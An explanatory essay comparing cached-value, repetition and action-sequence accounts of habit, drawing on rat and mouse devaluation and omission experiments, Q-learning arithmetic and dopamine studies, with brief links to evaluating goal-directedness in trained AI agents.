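# Three accounts of habit and what they predict for trained AI agents

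## Habits, devaluation tests and trained policies

In the psychology of learning, a habit is an action that a familiar situation triggers more or less automatically, regardless of the action's outcome. A goal-directed action, by contrast, is one an agent chooses because of the outcome it expects and how much it now values that outcome. The two can look identical as long as nothing changes. A rat that presses a lever for sugar water may be pressing to get the sugar water, or because the lever triggers the action. The difference appears once the rats no longer want the sugar water, when some stop pressing and others continue.

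Learning theorists have studied this persistence since the early 1980s and have proposed several rival explanations. Artificial agents raise a related puzzle. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained in two stages kept the values they had learned for features of the first stage's goal, even when the second stage's objective no longer included those features. The experiment retrained the agents and did not test them for habits. Still, an observer of these agents, much like the psychologist watching the rat, is unsure whether the behaviour serves a goal or is left over from training.

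### Making the outcome worthless

The standard way to tell the two kinds of action apart is outcome devaluation. After training, the experimenter makes the outcome worthless to the animal and then observes whether the animal still performs the action that earned it. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams in which animals learned a simple task such as pressing a lever for a reward. They then received the reward together with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and went back to the task with no reward on offer. Animals that had little further training after learning the task responded less.

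*Habits, action sequences and reinforcement learning* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2012) reports an experiment that shows the effect of further training. Four groups of eight rats learned to press a lever for a 20% sucrose solution on random-interval schedules, under which a press delivers sucrose only after an unpredictable time has passed since the last delivery. Moderately trained rats earned 120 deliveries. Overtrained rats had eight more sessions of 30 deliveries each, for a total of 360. At each level of training, half of the rats then ate their fill of sucrose and the other half of ordinary chow. Finally, all the rats had a five-minute extinction test, in which pressing the lever delivered nothing.

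The chow controls for fullness. A rat that has just eaten a lot may press less for any food, so the experimenters compare the sucrose-fed rats with rats that are full of chow. If the sucrose-fed rats press less, it must be because sucrose in particular has lost its appeal.

Withholding the sucrose during the test rules out another explanation for reduced pressing. If a rat already full of sucrose kept earning more, it could learn by trial and error that pressing was no longer worthwhile, even without knowing what the lever produces. In extinction, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings sucrose and that sucrose is no longer worth having.

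Testing in extinction makes all the rats press less over time because no reward arrives, so a fall in pressing between training and test is not evidence of goal-directed control. Researchers have to compare the devalued and non-devalued groups under the same extinction conditions. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, point out that the difference between the groups is often largest at the start of the test, and that a long test can hide it because both groups end up pressing very little. They recommend that researchers publish the whole curve for both conditions.

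Among the moderately trained rats, those full of sucrose pressed less than those full of chow (F(1,28) = 9.1, p < 0.05; F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them). The two overtrained groups did not differ (F < 1), but with only eight rats in each group, the experiment might have been too small to detect a difference. The interaction between training and devaluation therefore matters more than either comparison alone. It was significant (F(1,28) = 7.13, p < 0.05), which is direct evidence that extra training weakened the effect of devaluation, although it does not establish that the effect fell to zero.

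### Reversing the contingency

The same rats then took a second test. After one retraining session of 30 deliveries, the experimenters put some of them on an omission schedule, a reversed contingency in which the trained action delays or cancels the reward. Sucrose now came every ten seconds without any pressing, and a press delayed it by ten seconds, so a rat got the most sucrose by leaving the lever alone. Rats in a yoked control group received sucrose at the same times as the omission group, but their presses had no effect on it, so the groups differed only in the consequence of pressing.

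Moderately trained rats on the omission schedule pressed less than their yoked controls (F(1,28) = 7.8, p < 0.05), but overtrained rats did not (F < 1). The interaction between training and contingency was again significant (F(1,28) = 5.1, p < 0.05).

In an omission test, unlike in a devaluation test, the sucrose keeps its value and is still delivered, so a rat can learn from experience that pressing now deprives it of food. A rat that only lacked information about the outcome should therefore adjust quickly. The overtrained rats did not, and Dezfouli and Balleine base much of their argument about the nature of habits on this result.

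Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, found the same pattern in mice working for a flavoured drink. Some mice had two days on the final training schedule and others had seven. In the devaluation test, each of the 27 mice was tested twice, once after drinking its fill of the flavour it had worked for and once after drinking another flavour. The researchers divided presses on the devalued day by total presses across both days, so 0.5 means no sensitivity to devaluation and 0 means the mouse stopped pressing completely on the devalued day. Mice with two days of training pressed less after devaluation, but the overtrained mice, which had seven, did not (interaction F(1,25) = 29.57, p < 0.0001). On the omission schedule, the overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so earned fewer rewards.

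In the same study, Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that earlier work had tied to habits, and overtrained mice became sensitive to both tests again. The mice must still have known what the lever produced, even though that knowledge was not controlling their lever presses during the habit.

Without evidence of this kind, insensitivity to devaluation is harder to interpret. Watson and colleagues note that an animal may fail a devaluation test because it is confused, because it never learned what the action produces, or because it is trying out alternatives once the rewards stop. The devaluation may also have failed. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) had 107 students press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars that added to their pay. After one or three days of training, the experimenters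 told them that one of the two would now reduce their pay. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to the change (interaction F(1,105) = 1.94, p = 0.166). People who adjusted their pressing least also tended to report a smaller difference in pleasantness between the two outcomes (a rank correlation of 0.32). Some of the apparent habits were probably goal-directed attempts to get something that the experimenters wrongly assumed was worthless to the participants.

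Overtraining does not always make rats insensitive to devaluation either. When rats learn two different actions for two different rewards, their responses stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training, according to *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005).

### States, values and policies

Theorists state the explanations precisely using the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn from reward which actions to take. At each step the agent is in a state *s*, meaning the parts of its situation that matter to the task. It takes an action *a*, receives a numerical reward *r*, and enters a new state. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In many AI systems the policy is a neural network that takes an observation and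 outputs a raw score, or logit, for every available action. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities.

The value of an action is the total reward that the agent can expect after taking it. In the definition that Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give, later rewards count for less:

Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward immediately after the action, r₂ is the next reward, and so on. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. E is the average over everything that may happen if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy.

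In model-based learning, an agent learns to estimate which state each action leads to and how much reward each state holds. It then uses this model to look ahead and work out what each action is worth. In model-free learning, the agent has no such model. Experience gradually adjusts either a stored value for each action or the policy itself, and the agent acts on the result. Choosing this way is fast, but a stored value doesn't record which outcome it came from. Carvalho and colleagues class both agents that store action values and agents that store only a policy as model-free. The difference between storing values and storing only a policy matters for trained networks, because a policy can strongly favour an action without containing any estimate of what that action is worth.

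The running example is a simple version of the rat's task, adapted from Daw and colleagues. The rat starts with an empty food tray. If it presses the lever, a pellet drops into the tray, and if it then enters the tray, it gets the pellet. Any other order of actions ends the trial with nothing. The pellet is worth 1 during training and 0 after devaluation. Because a trial has only two steps, we can leave out discounting by setting γ to 1.

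| State | Action | Result | Value in training | Value recomputed after devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tray empty | Press lever | Pellet drops into tray | 1 | 0 |
| Tray empty | Enter tray | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Pellet in tray | Enter tray | Rat obtains pellet | 1 | 0 |
| Pellet in tray | Press lever | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

As soon as a rat that looks ahead knows that the pellet is worthless, the last column applies to it, even if it has not touched the lever since. It then has no reason to prefer pressing to anything else. In their own simulations, Dezfouli and Balleine set the devalued reward to −1, as if the food had become unpleasant, which gives the animal a reason to avoid pressing.

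### Three explanations for the same press

The overtrained rat keeps pressing the lever after the reward is devalued. On one account, it acts on a cached value, a stored estimate of future reward, which is still 1 because nothing has happened at the lever to change it. On another, reward plays no part in the habit, and each press made the next one more likely in that situation regardless of the outcome, until after thousands of presses the tendency was strong enough to produce the behavior by itself. Dezfouli and Balleine argue instead that the press has become part of an action chunk, a sequence that the rat selects and carries out as one unit without evaluating the steps inside it.

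All three accounts predict that an overtrained rat will keep pressing in the extinction test, at least for a while. They differ on what the rat has learned, and therefore on what would make it stop.

To run the test on a trained network, the experimenter has to include the pellet's loss of value in the network's inputs. Without that information, the network will keep pressing regardless of what it learned in training. Inability can also look like habit. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure on a behavioural test may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes criteria for separating the two cases. An excess of habit should produce insensitivity only after extended training, leave the agent's knowledge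 of which response earns which outcome intact, and disappear when the experimenter silences the pathway from cue to response. If the fault lies in goal-directed control, insensitivity should be about as common after brief training, the knowledge should be impaired, and silencing the pathway should not help. The silencing test works only if the experimenter can tell the agent's habitual and goal-directed components apart, and many networks may have no such division.

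Persistence alone is also a poor guide to goals. One measure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many measurements a model takes before it settles on an estimate of a height. A model stuck repeating its output would score highly too, so a high count could reflect either habit or deliberation.

Suppose a network has the information and can use it, but still presses the lever. It may be acting on a stored value, repeating what it has most often done, or finishing a sequence it has already begun. It may also have come to pursue pellets, or the pressing itself, as an intrinsic goal, which is an outcome sought for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Which of these explains a given network's behavior, and can its failure on the test reveal a goal at all?

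## Habits as stored values

An animal that has learned how much reward an action usually brings can act on that stored value without working out what the action leads to. To explain habits, Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain has two controllers, one that predicts outcomes using a model of the task and one that relies on stored, or cached, values, and that long training tends to shift control to the second.

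### How a value is learned

Daw and colleagues call looking ahead "tree search" because the controller follows each action to the state it leads to, then follows each action available there, and so on until it reaches an outcome.

The caching controller does no such search. It learns from experience, and a common formula for this learning is Q-learning, which Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, use as their example of a model-free method. After each action, the agent corrects the value it has stored for that action:

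Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state that the action led to, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value stored for any action available there, or zero if the trial is over. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far one experience moves the stored value. The part in square brackets is the reward prediction error, which is the reward the agent received, plus what it can now expect, minus what it expected before.

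Suppose α is 0.1 and every value starts at 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can first treat pressing the lever and collecting the pellet as a single step with a reward of 1. The first press raises the stored value to 0.1, and the second raises it to 0.19. After ten presses it is 0.65, and after a hundred it is just short of 1. By then the prediction error is almost zero, because the rat gets what it expects.

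Next, the experimenter makes the pellets worthless to the rat, away from the lever. The rat updates the value of pressing only when it presses, so the value stays near 1. If presses then deliver the worthless pellets, r is 0 and each press removes a tenth of the remaining value. After ten presses the value is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

In the full task, pressing the lever and entering the tray are separate steps. Pressing brings no reward by itself, so its value moves towards the value of entering the tray. It changes more slowly because the value of entering the tray has to change first.

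| Stage | Value of pressing, one step | Value of pressing, two steps |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 rewarded trials | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| After 50 rewarded trials | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| After 100 rewarded trials | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After devaluation away from the lever | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After 10 trials with worthless pellets | 0.35 | 0.74 |

Learning one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. It means the agent doesn't have to look ahead, but the outcome takes longer to affect the estimates for actions early in a sequence.

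The rat stores a single number for each action, in units of reward, with no record of which outcome produced it. A rat that presses a lever for sugar water and pulls a chain for pellets, and likes the two equally, might store a value of 1 for each action. If it then stops liking pellets, it can't tell from the two numbers which one should fall.

A stored value is still an estimate of reward, however. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) contrasts model-free learning, in which a cue brings up a summary of past reward, with the older theory that the cue activates the response directly. If a habit is a stored value, a change in reward at the lever itself should change the habit.

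### Why long training favours the cache

Neither controller is better in every situation. Tree search makes good use of limited experience, because one new fact about the tray immediately changes the calculated value of pressing. But a long search takes time and memory, errors build up at each step, and in a large task the agent has to leave some branches unexplored. Looking up a cached value takes almost no computation, but the value may be out of date.

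Daw and colleagues treat both controllers as ways to maximize reward. They contrast this with economic theories in which an impulsive system interferes with a rational one. In their view, acting out of habit makes sense whenever the cached value is the more accurate estimate.

The brain therefore needs a way to judge each controller's accuracy. In the model, each controller keeps a probability distribution over an action's true value, and the variance of that distribution measures the controller's uncertainty. For each action, the agent uses the mean estimate from the controller with the smaller variance. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where a larger β makes it favour the highest value more strongly. Uncertainty here means not knowing the odds, so if a rat has learned precisely that a lever gives a reward half the time, the value of pressing it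 is not uncertain.

Daw and colleagues simulated the lever task with both controllers starting out equally uncertain. Early in training, tree search gave the less uncertain estimates because it learns more from each trial. With further training both uncertainties fell, but they levelled off above zero because both controllers give less weight to old observations in case the task has changed. The model also adds some computational noise for the extra step of search needed to evaluate a press, but none for retrieving a cached value. After long training, the cached value of pressing was therefore less uncertain than the tree-search estimate, and pressing became insensitive to devaluation.

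The same reasoning predicts two cases in which overtraining should not produce a habit. Entering the tray is only one step from the pellet, so tree search adds less noise and continues to control the action. When a rat learns two actions for two different rewards, its experience is spread over more states and actions, so the cached values remain too uncertain to control its behavior. This fits the finding that such rats stay sensitive to devaluation. The evidence about entering the tray is weaker, because in the experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, the effect was significant only when intact rats were pooled with two groups of rats that had brain lesions.

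Lesion studies also support the idea of separate controllers. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, or loss of its dopamine supply, leaves overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation. Damage to the prelimbic area, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it. Each system can apparently control behaviour when the other is impaired.

The rule for choosing between the systems is less well established. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) points out that Daw and colleagues added noise to the estimated values instead of modeling incomplete search explicitly. The switch to habitual pressing depends on that noise, even though a rat has very little to search in a two-step task. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) describes later models that compare the systems' reliability, or their benefits and drawbacks,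 but in which the systems still compete for control. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) describes uncertainty as a natural explanation of how habits emerge, but says that arbitration needs much more work.

### Evidence that brains store values

Some of the support comes from dopamine neurons, which respond to a reward early in learning and later to the stimulus that predicts it. The prediction error in Q-learning behaves similarly. Once entering the tray has a value of 1, the pellet produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0, while an unexpected signal that a pellet is available raises the expected reward and so produces a positive error. This similarity is good evidence that the brain computes errors in predicted reward, but it does not establish that the resulting values control an overtrained lever press. In Dezfouli and Balleine's account, the same error signal helps determine which actions become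 linked into a sequence.

Evidence from people comes mainly from the two-step task. As Morris and Cushman describe it, a participant first chooses left or right. Left leads to a green screen 80% of the time and to a yellow one otherwise, and right does the reverse. A second choice on that screen may earn a reward, with odds that drift during the experiment. Suppose left leads to yellow and the participant is rewarded there. Someone who plans will now favour right, the usual route to yellow, while someone who relies on cached values will repeat left, because reward followed it. Cached values therefore produce a main effect of reward, in which people repeat a rewarded first choice whichever screen it led to. Planning produces an interaction, in which the effect of reward depends on whether the transition was common or rare. People consistently show both patterns.

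The main effect suggests that people store values. It is weaker evidence that stored values explain overtrained habits, because rewards in the two-step task keep changing, while most habit experiments keep them stable, as Melnikoff and colleagues note. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) reports doubts that behaviour in the task corresponds closely to other measures of habit. Planned sequences of actions can also produce the main effect, so Morris and Cushman later modified the task. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) warns more generally against overconfidence in matching model-free and model-based algorithms to processes in the mind.

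### The problem of omission

Dezfouli and Balleine accept that cached values explain why overtrained rats ignore devaluation. They object that overtrained rats also kept pressing under the omission schedule, when prediction errors should have corrected those values.

The running example shows how quickly a cached habit could change. In a simplified omission schedule, pressing the lever cancels the reward and leaving it alone earns the reward. At the end of training, pressing has a value of 1 and leaving the lever alone has a value of 0. The rat's first press under omission produces an error of −1, and the first time it leaves the lever alone produces an error of +1. With a learning rate of 0.1, seven experiences of each are enough to reverse the preference, bringing the value of pressing to 0.48 and the value of leaving the lever alone to 0.52.

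Dezfouli and Balleine also argue that this error signal should make overtrained actions more sensitive to the new contingency than goal-directed ones. That seems too strong. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of pressing is already almost exactly 1 after the 120 rewards that the moderately trained rats earned, so another 240 rewards would barely increase the error. A planner could also adjust as soon as it had learned the new contingency. But their objection only requires a cached habit to give way fairly quickly, and the overtrained rats showed no sign of this.

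The actual schedule was also gentler than the simplified one, because pressing only delayed the sucrose. Most presses on a random-interval schedule earn nothing, so an unrewarded press would not have been very surprising. Both would mean smaller prediction errors and slower learning. Even so, if pressing depended on a cached value, the omission group should eventually have pressed less than its controls, because sucrose could arrive just after a press only in the control group.

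Manusky and colleagues gave their mice longer to learn. For an hour, the drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, which restarted the 20 seconds. A mouse that never pressed could have earned about 180 rewards. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others during this hour and in a ten-minute test without rewards the next day (t(24) = 3.55, p = 0.0016; t compares the averages of two groups). These are totals for each session, so the overtrained mice may still have slowed down gradually, but not enough to catch up with the others within the hour.

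Arbitration adds to the difficulty. Daw and colleagues predicted that unexpected changes in a task's contingencies would favour the planner's tree search, because little past experience would still be relevant. In the arbitration model that *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* (2024) uses, the uncertainty of cached values depends on the size of recent reward prediction errors. An omission schedule that produced large errors would therefore tend to return control to the planner, which could learn to stop pressing the lever. The habit should end when either the cached value falls or the planner takes over, but neither happened quickly in the overtrained animals.

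It is unclear how far the objection applies to people. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) weakened the link between response and reward, but this test did not detect habits. The paper also notes that if responding has no downside, it makes sense to continue as long as it raises the chance of reward at all. Omission avoids this second problem because every press delays the reward.

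### Could learning slow down?

One reply is that learning rates fall with training. Dezfouli and Balleine trace this idea to earlier work by Peter Dayan, who helped develop the two-controller theory, and his collaborators. After long training on a stable task, values and policies might change so slowly that even reversing the contingency has little immediate effect.

If an agent estimates a value by averaging all its past rewards, its learning rate should fall with experience, because the nth reward moves the average only 1/n of the way toward that reward. Suppose the agent has made 120 rewarded presses. Ten unrewarded presses then lower the average from 1 to 0.92. After 360 rewarded presses, the same ten lower it only to 0.97. Bringing the average down to one half would take 120 unrewarded presses in the first case and 360 in the second. A falling learning rate can therefore explain why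 an overtrained rat is slow to respond to omission.

This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the task may change. An agent that gives less weight to old observations has a learning rate that stops falling, and if only the last few dozen rewards matter, the extra training adds little resistance. Daw and colleagues need the agent to discount old experience to explain why rats trained on two actions for two rewards stay goal-directed. With a much longer memory, the habit could withstand omission, but the cached values in the two-action task might then become reliable enough to control behavior there too. Some intermediate length of memory may fit both results. Their reported simulations cover devaluation but not omission, so they do not show whether such a length exists.

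In the mouse experiment, suppressing the dorsolateral striatum made overtrained mice sensitive to omission again, so long training had evidently not slowed all of their learning. If a low learning rate explains the habit, it must apply specifically to the cached values. Anyone who gives this explanation must also say why a planner that can still learn does not take control of the behavior.

Dezfouli and Balleine argue instead that a low learning rate cannot be the reason overtrained rats ignore devaluation. Devaluation tests take place in extinction, so the rat has no new outcome value to learn from at any learning rate.

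They are right about this, but it does not refute the account. Caching alone explains the devaluation result, because the value of pressing in the running example stays at 1 after devaluation whatever the learning rate. Slow learning is needed only to explain the omission result. Their answer does show that the cached-value account needs two assumptions to explain the two tests, whereas Dezfouli and Balleine want a single explanation. They acknowledge that some other version of model-free learning might explain both.

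Rats do get some feedback in extinction, because the sucrose stops coming. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten unrewarded presses would lower the stored value to about 0.35 whether or not the sucrose had been devalued. Rats in the devalued and non-devalued groups would therefore slow down together, and the test would still find no effect of devaluation. But if overtraining lowers the learning rate, overtrained rats should take longer to stop pressing in extinction than moderately trained rats, even when both still want the sucrose. They should also take longer to stop when each press delivers sucrose they no longer want. Either comparison would test the learning-rate reply separately from caching if the overtrained and moderately trained rats had the same reward schedule in training, because the schedule can also affect how long an animal persists.

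## Habits as repetition without values

A stored estimate of reward should change when the reward changes, yet overtrained rats kept pressing on the omission schedule. An older idea leaves reward out of the habit. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed two laws of learning. Under his law of effect, a response that leads to satisfaction becomes more firmly connected to the situation in which the animal made it. Under his law of exercise, the connection strengthens every time the animal makes the response in that situation, whether or not anything good follows.

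*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes model-free learning, which relies on cached values, as an influential modern version of the law of effect. In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) instead built a computational model in which taking an action strengthens it directly and the habit system never encodes outcomes. Psychologists who study everyday behaviour had already moved towards this view. In *A new look at habits and the habit-goal interface*, Wood and Neal (2007) argued that people gradually associate a response with whatever has regularly accompanied it, such as a place or a preceding action, until the context triggers the response without first activating a goal.

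### What each press adds

The model gives every response in every situation a habit strength, H(s, a). After each action, the agent updates the strengths of all the responses available in that situation. Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2024), in *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, use the same rule in a model of their own:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α_H[x(a) − H(s, a)]

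Here x(a) is 1 for the action the agent has just taken and 0 for every other action, and α_H is the learning rate for habits. The rule has the same form as Q-learning but contains no reward. The term in square brackets is an action prediction error, the difference between what the agent did and how strongly its habits predicted it.

Suppose α_H is 0.01, all strengths start at 0, and the rat presses the lever every time it finds the tray empty. After *n* presses the habit strength is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.70 after 120 presses and 0.95 after 300. The calculation doesn't involve the pellets, so making them worthless leaves the strength at 0.95. In the extinction test, each further press raises the strength slightly, and it falls only when the rat does something else in the same situation.

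By contrast, the cached value from the previous section falls when the rat presses and gets nothing, and doesn't change when the rat does something else.

| Stage | Cached value of pressing (rate 0.1) | Habit strength of pressing (rate 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| After 300 rewarded presses | 1.00 | 0.951 |
| After devaluation away from the lever | 1.00 | 0.951 |
| After 10 unrewarded presses in the test | 0.35 | 0.956 |
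| After 10 occasions of doing something else instead | 1.00 | 0.860 |

The two learning rates affect how far the numbers move, but not their direction. Changing the habit takes a lot of practice at something else. If the rat entered the empty tray every time instead of pressing, it would have to do so 67 times before the new response became stronger than the old one.

Zhang and colleagues report that Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig used much smaller rates, such as 0.001, with longer training to match, around 6,000 trials. At a rate of 0.001, 300 presses would produce a habit strength of only 0.26. The simulations can therefore show that long training produces a habit, but they don't predict how many presses a real rat needs.

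On this account, unrewarded presses strengthen a habit as much as rewarded ones, so the number of sucrose deliveries is also a poor measure of training. Two rats that earned the same amount of sucrose on a random-interval schedule may have pressed very different numbers of times, and so could have habits of different strength.

### Where the first press comes from

The obvious objection is that repetition cannot explain why the rat started pressing the lever. The rule strengthens whatever the rat does, so a rat that pressed the lever and sniffed the corner equally often would acquire both habits equally. The law of effect can explain the pressing, since only pressing brings food.

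Miller and colleagues' model also has a goal-directed controller, which learns from experience which actions produce reward and uses information about the task to estimate each action's value. Early in training, this controller makes the rat press because pressing brings a pellet. The habit system updates its strengths after every action, whichever controller chose it. If the goal-directed controller keeps choosing the same action in the same situation, the habit system therefore learns to choose it as well. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, describe this as passing behaviour from one system to the other.

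The same chapter describes a model by Karl Friston and colleagues that reaches a similar result without this particular habit rule. A simulated animal starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze with food in either the left or the right arm. A cue at the bottom shows which arm holds the food. At first the animal goes to look at the cue. After about 20 trials with the food in the same place, it goes straight to the food. Meanwhile, it has learned which move it usually makes from each position by observing its own goal-directed behaviour. Those expectations can then guide it without any estimate of value, and they are insensitive to devaluation.

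This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but it makes the repetition account less simple than its learning rule suggests, because the goal-directed controller has to do all the learning about reward. A habit system of this kind cannot improve on the behaviour it copies, and it will copy a poor choice as readily as a good one if the animal makes it often enough.

The model also needs some way to combine the two controllers. It computes a weighted mixture of their recommendations. Leaving out scaling constants, the preference for each action is

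wQ(s, a) + (1 − w)H(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is now the value that the goal-directed controller calculates, and *w*, between 0 and 1, is that controller's weight. The agent then chooses actions with higher preferences more often. As Zhang and colleagues summarize the rule for setting the weight, a controller gains influence when it distinguishes sharply between the available responses. For the goal-directed controller, that means some responses affect the outcome much more than others. For the habit system, it means one response has become much stronger than the rest.

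In the running example, suppose devaluation has made the pellet unpleasant, with a value of −1, and every alternative to pressing has a value and a habit strength of 0. The rat then prefers pressing only if (1 − *w*)*H* is greater than *w*. After 30 presses the habit strength *H* is 0.26, so the goal-directed weight *w* must be below 0.21. After 300 presses, any weight below 0.49 is enough. Long training therefore strengthens the preference for pressing in two ways, by raising the habit strength and by shifting weight away from the goal-directed controller.

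### What the model reproduces

*Habits without Values* reports simulations of four kinds of result, the first of which is outcome devaluation. After little training, the goal-directed controller still mostly controls behaviour, so the simulated animal presses the lever less once the food loses its value. After long training, the habit system controls behaviour and has no information about the food, so the animal keeps pressing.

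Contingency degradation, in which food may arrive whether or not the animal presses, works in much the same way. The goal-directed controller learns that pressing makes little difference to whether food arrives, while habit strength stays high as long as the animal keeps pressing.

The model also reproduces the effect of the reward schedule on how fast habits form. Animals tend to become habitual sooner on interval schedules, where pressing faster earns little extra, than on ratio schedules, where every reward takes a certain number of presses. Repetition alone would predict the reverse, since ratio schedules usually produce more pressing. The weighting rule can account for the difference. On an interval schedule, pressing has a weaker effect on how much food the animal gets, so the goal-directed controller has less influence and the habit takes over sooner. This result therefore depends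 on how the model assumes the two controllers share control, as well as on its learning rule for habits.

The remaining result is perseveration, the tendency of people and animals to repeat earlier choices regardless of feedback. Habit strength makes an agent repeat a choice after a failure as well as after a reward. In the two-step task, it would therefore raise the overall rate of choosing the same side again but would not by itself produce the main effect of reward.

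The interaction between the controllers is easiest to see when the better action changes. Miller and colleagues describe a simulation in which action A initially earned a reward half the time and action B never did. After 1,000 trials, the experimenters swapped the two probabilities. The goal-directed controller soon learned that B was better. The habit system kept favouring A until long after the change, switching to B only once the agent had been choosing B consistently. In the meantime, the weight shifted back towards the goal-directed controller.

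The same process would operate on an omission schedule. The animal loses food with each press, which lowers the value that the goal-directed controller assigns to pressing, but each press also strengthens the habit. The habit can begin to weaken only after the goal-directed controller has regained enough influence to make the animal do something else. An overtrained animal should therefore find omission difficult even if its learning has not slowed. The model also fits the finding that mice became sensitive to omission when Manusky and colleagues suppressed the dorsolateral striatum, if that region holds the habit and the rest of the brain had learned the new contingency. It is still unclear under this model why the goal-directed system did not regain control within an hour in the untreated mice. The explanation depends on the weighting rule, which is less firmly established than either controller.

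Zhang and colleagues have a more basic doubt about that rule, because they see strong evidence for separate habit and goal-directed systems but little for an arbitrator that decides between them. In their model, the animal accumulates a preference for each response until one reaches a threshold. Stronger habits start closer to the threshold, and the animal's current goals determine how fast each preference grows. A strong habit can therefore reach the threshold before goals have had much influence, without any arbitrator.

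In one simulation, 500 agents pressed a lever for food, with either 40 or 240 training trials. Pressing produced food 60% of the time. After moderate training, the agents whose food had lost its value stopped pressing much sooner than the others. After long training, pressing declined almost in parallel in the two groups. This insensitivity to the food's value took about 170 trials to develop, but moderate training was enough if the habit learning rate was above 0.15.

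With two levers and two foods, the simulated animals remained sensitive to devaluation after long training, as real rats do. They divided their presses between the levers, and each press on one weakened the habit of pressing the other, so both habit strengths stayed around 0.5. Daw and colleagues explain this finding by the greater uncertainty of the cached values. In the repetition account, it results from competition between responses in the same situation.

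This account matches devaluation experiments less closely than it first appears to. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier simulations, including those in *Habits without Values*, mainly compared pressing before and after devaluation, rather than comparing the devalued and non-devalued groups. In their own simulation, the devalued group nearly always pressed slightly less than the non-devalued group, even after long training.

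Any account in which each press strengthens the habit has trouble explaining why pressing declines in extinction. If overtrained animals slow down, these models can only attribute it to the goal-directed system overcoming the habit. That system already treats the devalued food as worthless, so animals whose food was devalued should slow down first, unless the system learns that the food has stopped coming before it regains much control. The repetition account therefore predicts that a small effect of devaluation may appear partway through the test.

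All of this evidence comes from simulations, as The Brown Daily Herald noted in *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019). The University of Warwick (2019) described tests on people as the next stage when it announced the research. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) have since found that choosing a response more often during training makes the habit stronger when it is later tested.

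### A teaching signal for repetition

If brains learn habits by repetition, they need a signal that tracks when an action was unexpected, regardless of how well it turned out. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for one in mice. They focused on the tail of the striatum, the rear part of a deep brain region that helps select actions.

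A mouse started each trial by putting its nose into a central port. It then heard half a second of overlapping tones, mostly low (5–10 kHz) or mostly high (20–40 kHz). One kind of sound meant that the left port would deliver a drop of water, and the other meant that the right port would. To test whether the tail of the striatum was necessary, the researchers destroyed it in 11 mice before training. These mice learned more slowly than 10 controls (p = 0.0006) and reached a lower maximum performance (p = 0.0023). Destroying only the dopamine neurons that project to the tail had similar effects in 9 mice.

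Dopamine in the tail of the striatum increased when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and hardly responded to the water reward. Dopamine in the ventral striatum, further forward, responded strongly to reward. Movement alone could not explain the signal in the tail, because it shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers accounted for changes in speed and turning angle. The signal was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice in response to the same sound on the previous trial. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the dopamine response to the same movement grew (p = 0.01, six mice). Although the movement was just as familiar as before, the new sound did not predict it. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change the signal in the tail.

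These recordings match an action prediction error. To test whether the signal also drives learning, the researchers used light to stimulate dopamine release in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain. They did this as the mouse stood at the central port, on trials where the sound called for the opposite side. Over the session the mice became biased towards that side (p = 0.018 at the lower light intensity and p < 0.001 at the higher). The bias did not appear immediately on the stimulated trials, so the light was affecting learning and not just triggering a movement. Stimulating the ventral striatum at the same moment had no significant effect, and neither did stimulating the tail when the mouse reached the side port and found out whether it had earned water.

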